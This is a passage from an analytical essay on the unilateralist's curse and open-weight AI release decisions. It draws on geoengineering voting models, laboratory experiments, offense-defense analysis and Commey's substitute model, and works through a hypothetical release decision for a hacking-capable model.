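The number λ says how bad an excess is compared with a shortfall. Weitzman sets it above one half, because overdoing geoengineering seems riskier than underdoing it. He also assumes that the particles cost practically nothing and that other countries can't reverse their effect. Any country that wants more can then add more, and this stops only when the keenest country is satisfied:

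y = max(x_1, …, x_n)

Suppose that five equally populous countries want 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 units, and that λ is 3/4. They end up with 10 units, and their losses add up to 22.5. The best amount for the group is 2 units, with a total loss of 3.5. With no geoengineering, the total loss would be only 5. The fifth country gets the amount it wanted, and telling it more about the climate would not change its mind.

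Weitzman proves that a vote can produce the best amount if an increase needs a share λ of the votes and a decrease needs only 1 − λ. With λ at 3/4, a proposal to go from 1 unit to 2 wins 80% of the votes and passes, while a proposal to go from 2 to 3 wins 60% and fails. In the model of the curse, a majority vote works by cancelling out mistakes. Weitzman's vote instead balances interests, so the people affected need a say even if they have no information that the others lack. Weitzman admits that the voting scheme is almost surely naive, since countries rarely let an international vote bind them.

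*Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues, 2020) tested the theory with groups of six teams playing for money. In each group, two teams earned the most if the total contribution was 2, two if it was 6, and two if it was 10. Every team knew the others' payoffs. The best total for the group was 6, but the average total was 9.8, and the groups earned 82% of what they could have. The teams that wanted 10 made 86% of the contributions. Sharing all the information did not prevent the excess, because misinformation had not caused it.

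In other sessions, teams could also pay to cancel each other's contributions. The average total fell to 5.97, almost exactly the best amount, but the groups earned only 34% of the possible surplus. Some teams paid to undo what others had paid for, and the total was often far above or below 6. Being able to reverse someone else's decision therefore gives only partial protection when people want different things.

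*Solar Geoengineering, Free-Driving and Conflict* (Cherry, Kroll and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment with 192 students in groups of three. The students again chose too much geoengineering, but they behaved less extremely than the theory predicts. Those who wanted the most usually contributed less than their ideal amount, and the others usually contributed something. In one version, only the largest contribution counted, which slightly reduced the excess. That version is closer to publishing AI models, because the strongest published model determines how capable a model people can download, and several weaker ones don't add up to it.

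Some of the disagreement over open weights looks like free driving. In July 2026 a coalition of developers, cloud companies and open-source organisations argued that open weights strengthen competition and keep customers from depending on one supplier. Someone who fears concentrated power more than misuse could accept every test result for Kimi K3 and still want Moonshot to publish its weights.

Countries and companies also differ in how much they stand to gain or lose. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Beyond DeepSeek* that government support has substantially helped the development of Chinese open-weight models but is not guaranteed to continue. A government that gains influence when people abroad use these models may accept risks that foreign hospitals and companies would bear.

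### Telling the explanations apart

The three explanations predict different reactions to the same events.

| | Honest misjudgment | Private gain | Different values or exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actor learns what others know | It may change its mind | Little effect | Little effect |
| It learns that many others declined | A careful actor hesitates | It may hurry to be first | Little effect |
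| It becomes liable for harm | Little effect if it expects no harm | Strong effect | Some effect if the penalty is large |
| What would help | Shared evidence and discussion | Law or different incentives | A vote or bargain that includes those affected |

Economists use the second of these reactions to study auctions. If bidders value an item differently and each knows their own value, the winner learns nothing new about that value by beating many rivals. But if the item has one true value that everyone is trying to guess, the winner's curse applies, and it gets worse with more rivals. Haile, Hong and Shum, in *Nonparametric Tests for Common Values at First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions*, therefore tested whether the expected value of winning fell as the number of bidders rose. They consistently found no sign of a common value in US Forest Service auctions where buyers paid per unit of timber,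 but the evidence was mixed where buyers paid a lump sum.

There are far too few AI releases for a statistical test like this, and individual reactions are hard to interpret. The Brown students saw the number of people who could copy GPT-2 as a reason to publish, whereas a careful actor who was worried about being wrong would have seen it as a reason not to. But the business students who bid on piles of coins also gave too little thought to their rivals, and they were making an honest mistake. An actor who ignores the others may therefore be selfish, or may not have thought about why the others held back.

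Motives are also usually mixed, as one would expect statistically of whoever acts first. Suppose five developers differ independently in how far they overestimate the benefits, how much they would profit, and how much they value openness for its own sake. If these three factors vary equally and count equally, the developer with the highest total will on average be about 0.67 standard deviations above the mean on each. The most permissive developer is therefore likely to be somewhat too optimistic, to have somewhat more to gain, and to care somewhat more about openness, and there may be no single real cause of its decision.

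A company's own explanation doesn't settle the matter either. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder said that secrecy protects a lead only briefly and that publishing attracts talent. In its December 2026 policy, the company instead said that open weights speed up research, let outsiders inspect its models, and let users keep control of their data, as 观察者网 reports. Both accounts may be sincere, but the first came from an interview about the company's strategy and the second from a document about public risk, and each contained the reasons most likely to appeal to its audience.

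Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence. 刘 reports in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai that Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to gain time to improve its safeguards. A two-month delay is a large sacrifice when competitors are close behind, but outsiders can't tell whether the company would have been ready in November.

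Honest error explains the botulinum case best, since the discoverers gave up sole control of the strain and other laboratories' tests then settled the question. The Brown students had little money at stake and disagreed with OpenAI partly about facts, such as whether defenders needed the weights, so they come closest to the well-meaning optimist in the model of the curse. The LLaMA leak can't be classified, because nobody knows who did it or why. For R1, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, business interests explain the releases at least as well as error does. Sharing more test results would probably affect such releases less than a change in Chinese law or in how the companies earn money would.

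### How independent were the judgments?

The model of the curse also assumes that each actor judges independently, but AI developers increasingly rely on the same evidence. They read the same reports from the British and American testing institutes and compare their models with each other's. OpenAI measured gpt-oss against models from DeepSeek and Moonshot, and DeepSeek now sorts its own models by what other developers have released. ChinaTechNews reports that Concordia AI helped write the framework behind DeepSeek's red lines and also tested one of DeepSeek's models. A blind spot at Concordia could therefore affect both the rules and the evidence.

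Shared errors make several laboratories behave more like one, which weakens the curse. But a developer that treats a competitor's release as evidence of safety can spread the competitor's mistake. Suppose again that half of all possible releases are worth +1 and half −1, and that developers judge them independently. If one given developer has examined a release and approved it, the release has an 84% chance of being good. If we know only that at least one of five developers approved it, the chance falls to 63%, because at least one of the five will often approve a bad release too. With twenty developers, it falls to 51%.

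*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that since 2023 the number of developers publishing open-weight models has grown faster than the number offering closed ones. As their number grows, the fact that a model was released becomes weaker evidence that releasing it was wise. If a second developer publishes because the first one did, a third may count two judgments in favour of release when there was only one.

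Restraint, like release, can spread by imitation. In 2019 Hugging Face and the developers of Grover openly followed OpenAI's cautious example, and after R1 several American laboratories published open-weight models of their own. If twelve laboratories hold back because one respected laboratory did, their restraint is little more evidence of danger than that one laboratory's decision.

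## What a release decision needs beyond the curse

A developer who accepts the argument for the unilateralist's curse should, under the principle of conformity, be more reluctant to release a model alone. How much more reluctant depends on who else could release something similar and why they haven't. Even a perfect correction for the curse only adjusts her estimate of the release's value, so she still needs a good estimate to start from.

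### How many actors, and whose votes?

Misjudging the number of capable actors can make harmful action more likely. If four laboratories in the example from Bostrom and colleagues each believe they have only one rival, they use a threshold of 0.54 instead of 1, and the chance that at least one takes the harmful step (V* = −1) rises from 8.8% to 22.5%.

Such mistakes are easy to make because laboratories often keep finished models private, as DeepMind did with Gopher for a year. The number of capable actors also changes quickly, so a developer who counts only today's will miss some who arrive within months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

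She also needs to distinguish the people who could publish a model from those who could use it. The number of potential publishers determines how strong the curse is, but how much good or harm a release does depends partly on how many people could use the model. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, point out that people without the hardware, money or skill may be unable to run a published model. For example, running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally took at least $200,000 worth of processors.

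A developer who holds or imagines a vote has to decide who takes part. There is a case for including outsiders, but Bostrom and colleagues also give a reason to exclude some capable actors. In their example, four of five nations agree to abide by a vote on a geoengineering project. The fifth wants to vote too, but will go ahead whatever the result. Letting it vote seems unfair, because it would influence the others without giving up any freedom of its own. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether it should get a vote. A developer can at least treat the opinion of a rival that would release regardless as evidence about the risks, without giving that rival a vote.

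### What the others' silence means

*The Unilateralist's Curse, an Explanation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises people to follow the group, so if nobody else has published a dangerous genome, they shouldn't either. The post also makes the important point that it is better to understand why the others haven't acted.

In *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a scientist infers from her colleagues' inaction that "they must all think it's a bad idea". That inference holds only if they could have published. Suppose there are three scientists whose impressions are each right 75% of the time. One thinks publishing would be good, and the other two would already have published if they agreed and were able to.

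| Chance that each of the other two was able to publish | Chance that publishing is good |
|---|---|
| 100% | 25% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 0% | 75% |

She should keep quiet in the first case and publish in the other two, even though all she has observed in each case is that no one else has published. A developer may therefore learn more by asking one rival what it did than by counting ten that have published nothing.

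### Certain rivals and sole holders

Even if a rival is certain to publish, a developer might give others a few more weeks by waiting, so she needs to know how soon the rival will publish and whether anyone will use the time.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, think researchers should disregard whether others will publish anyway and instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If five developers each publish because they expect the others to, all five may release something that each would have preferred withheld. Commey, by contrast, counts competitors' releases among the ways people obtain substitutes.

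The disagreement is partly about whether the developer is choosing a single release or a rule that everyone could follow. She has to take rivals' plans into account when predicting the effects of one release, but she can't when choosing a rule, because those plans may depend on hers. A reasonable compromise is to count models that rivals have already published and give little weight to those she expects them to publish.

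The curse is even less help to the sole holder of a useful result, such as the discoverers of botulinum toxin H. When only one actor can release the result, there is no curse to correct for. If others want it released, the spoiler case gives the holder a reason to doubt her own pessimism. But they may not know enough about the result to have an opinion, so she has to work out for herself what they could have done with it.

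### Does publication help attackers or defenders?

Shevlane and Dafoe offer a way to do this for research that people could misuse. They ask whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. They ask the same about defenders, and whether a fix exists, how many people would work on it, and how hard the fix would be to spread. They consider only security, so the developer must add other benefits, such as economic growth and scientific progress, separately.

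People gain most from a publication when they are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Different parts of a release help different people. A new idea may be most useful to a strong laboratory that hadn't thought of it, while code helps less skilled groups and weights help those who can't afford to train a model. Deciding whether to publish a model therefore involves separate decisions about the idea, the code and the weights.

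Much of the early debate over language models borrowed its assumptions from software security. OpenAI described the staged release of GPT-2 as an experiment in responsible disclosure. Aaron Gokaslan, who published a copy of the model, told Shevlane and Dafoe that security researchers often delay publication by only about a month, so OpenAI's delay of several months was too long. But a month is a sensible delay in software because a company can often repair a flaw in that time. Many other weaknesses are harder to repair:

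| Weakness | Possible fix | How the fix spreads |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a program | A patch, often within weeks | Often automatically, over the internet |
| A way to copy a building's master key | Locks without a master key | Somebody has to replace them in each building |
| Trust in a familiar voice on the telephone | Other ways to check who is calling | Many people have to change their habits |

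Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive. Even if a detector were reliable, somebody might have to monitor ordinary calls to use it. Detectors can also help attackers. Grover's developers found that their detector had more trouble catching articles that had already passed it, unless they retrained it on many such articles. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

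By 2026 the main worry was AI that attacks software, where the old habits ought to work best. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Oracle's Gambit* that they are failing there as well. Responsible disclosure works if attackers don't already know the flaw, if the company patches it before somebody else finds it, and if users install the patch before attackers can use it to build an exploit. AI makes all three less likely. Zhang also mentions early polling in which experts leaned towards thinking that attackers have the advantage, at least in the short term.

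Landolt and colleagues model a race between an attacker, who needs only a working exploit, and a defender, who must write a repair, test it and wait for users to install it. When both sides always had the newest model, replacing GPT-4o with Mythos Preview raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and barely changed the defender's welfare. Giving the defender Mythos Preview about 168 days early brought the frequency back to 0.27.

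The direction of this result is more convincing than the number of days. Landolt and colleagues took their estimates of the models' abilities from five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1, and left out competition between laboratories. OpenAI had a public model close to Mythos Preview within a month of its announcement, so Anthropic alone could not have secured 168 days for defenders.

### Whom does withholding delay?

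Commey's model allows for attackers getting a similar AI system elsewhere. Withholding a system delays only people who can't get the capability another way, so he considers several groups separately. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, might steal a system, copy it by training another on its answers, or use a foreign one. Defenders, such as software maintainers and small organisations, often lack those options. Opportunistic misusers take whatever is easy to get.

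Suppose that a group finds substitutes at a constant rate of λ a year. The share still without one after t years is e^(−λt). Immediate release gives the capability to everyone, so by that date it has added

q × e^(−λt)

where q is the value of the capability to that group. Commey uses rates of 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, 61% of the adversaries and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute without the release. If the capability is equally useful to both, release adds 0.39 of its value to the adversaries and 0.50 to the defenders.

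| Time after the decision | Added for sophisticated adversaries | Added for defenders | Added for opportunistic misusers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.62 | 0.70 | About 1 |
| 1 year | 0.39 | 0.50 | About 1 |
| 2 years | 0.15 | 0.25 | About 1 |

Opportunistic misusers gain most from release, because they would hardly ever find a substitute themselves. The first two columns of figures seem to favour release because they show only that defenders gain more than sophisticated adversaries, their most dangerous opponents. Suppose that full use of the capability by defenders prevents 10 units of harm and full use by sophisticated adversaries causes 10. After one year, release prevents about 1.1 units more harm than it causes. If opportunists would cause just 2 units, release instead causes 0.9 units more than it prevents. The developer must also subtract any expected losses from the weights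 staying available permanently.

Release can also add more for adversaries than for defenders from the start. If defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and adversaries at 0.2 a year, release adds 0.22 for defenders and 0.82 for adversaries.

Commey argues that safeguards can be worth including even if experts can remove them, because they still deter casual misuse. But Tse and colleagues point out that a skilled team can strip the safeguards and publish the altered model for ordinary users to download. Deterrence may therefore fade soon after release.

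### When a head start is useful

A developer can also give selected defenders the model first and publish it later. In Commey's model this creates a real head start only if the defenders put their protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a rate of μ a year, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of λ, and the developer waits τ years, the chance of success is

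μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

With Commey's rates of 2.5 for defenders and 0.95 for adversaries, a one-year wait succeeds 70% of the time. With slow defenders (0.5) and fast adversaries (4), it succeeds only 11% of the time, and even waiting forever would barely raise that figure. The slow pace of repairs to open-source software after Project Glasswing suggests that the second case is plausible.

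### Why the rates are not forecasts

Commey calls the rates illustrative and did not estimate them from data. The closest real figures are lags between models, such as the four to seven months AISI found for hacking. Such a lag measures the time between two release dates, not how long a particular hospital or criminal group needs to get a model working. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) notes that open weights replace fees for hosted access with costs for computing, engineering and checking the results.

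The model also assumes that each group finds substitutes independently. But when Moonshot publishes a model, adversaries and defenders can download it on the same day. Adversaries then have an advantage only if they have better hardware or skills, or routes such as theft. This weakens the case that withholding mainly delays defenders.

Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. The strictest policy was controlled access, and the loosest was releasing weights with minimal restrictions. Each policy was best for some combinations. With the widest range of assumptions, open weights with safeguards was best in 33.4% of combinations and controlled access in 32.3%. These percentages depend on which combinations Commey chose to test and are not probabilities, so they don't show which policy is better in a real case. The model is more useful for identifying what a developer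 should try to measure.

### A worked decision

A hypothetical laboratory is considering whether to publish the weights of a new model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in the software that controls water pumps. All the numbers below are invented.

The laboratory first estimates the value of publishing at 0.8, on the same scale as the thresholds of Bostrom and colleagues. It knows of one rival with a similar model and suspects two more. It should publish if it has one rival, since the threshold is then 0.54, but not if it has three, since the threshold is then 1. Because it can't determine how many rivals it has, it asks two outside teams to estimate the value of publishing too. A company that protects water systems puts it at −0.3, and a group that studies open models puts it at 0.1.

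If all three assessments are equally reliable and independent, the best estimate of the value falls from 0.4, based on the laboratory's assessment alone, to 0.15. Accounting for the rivals it hasn't consulted would lower the estimate further. The curse has already given the laboratory a reason to seek outside judgment and to require a stronger case before acting alone. On this evidence, the laboratory shouldn't publish yet.

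To decide what to do instead, it needs to know why the assessments differ. The outside teams help it estimate who would gain from publication over the next year. They expect sophisticated attackers to find substitutes at a rate of 2 a year and defenders at a rate of 1.

| Who or what is affected | Share without a substitute after one year | Value of full use | Effect of publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
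| Pump makers and water companies | 37% | +100 | +37 |
| Sophisticated attackers | 14% | −100 | −14 |
| Opportunistic misusers | About 100% | −20 | −20 |
| Permanent loss of control | | −10 | −10 |
| Total | | | −7 |

If opportunists would do only half as much harm, the total would be +3. The three assessments may therefore differ mainly because the teams disagree about amateurs, which no one could tell from the curse alone. A test of what amateurs can do with the model would be more useful than another general opinion.

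The laboratory also considers giving pump makers hosted access for six months before it decides about the weights. If they install protection at a rate of 2 a year, they have a 43% chance of finishing in that time and before attackers find a substitute. Waiting a year raises the chance to only 49%, while paying for engineers who double the speed of the repairs raises it to 63% within the original six months. The laboratory therefore pays for the engineers instead of announcing a longer delay.

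The laboratory also writes down what would make it reconsider. Commey suggests several such events, including a comparable foreign release, a large fall in running costs and a failure to install promised repairs. If a rival published a similar model in the third month, attackers and defenders could get most of the capability elsewhere, so every figure in the table would shrink. Publishing would do less harm but also less good, and the laboratory would have to redo the calculation.

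Some of the figures will remain matters of judgment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk when a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous, but that this depends on how much risk the decision-makers will tolerate. Here, the laboratory has to decide how many routine repairs would justify a small additional chance that a city loses its water supply. The city's residents may judge that trade-off differently from the laboratory.
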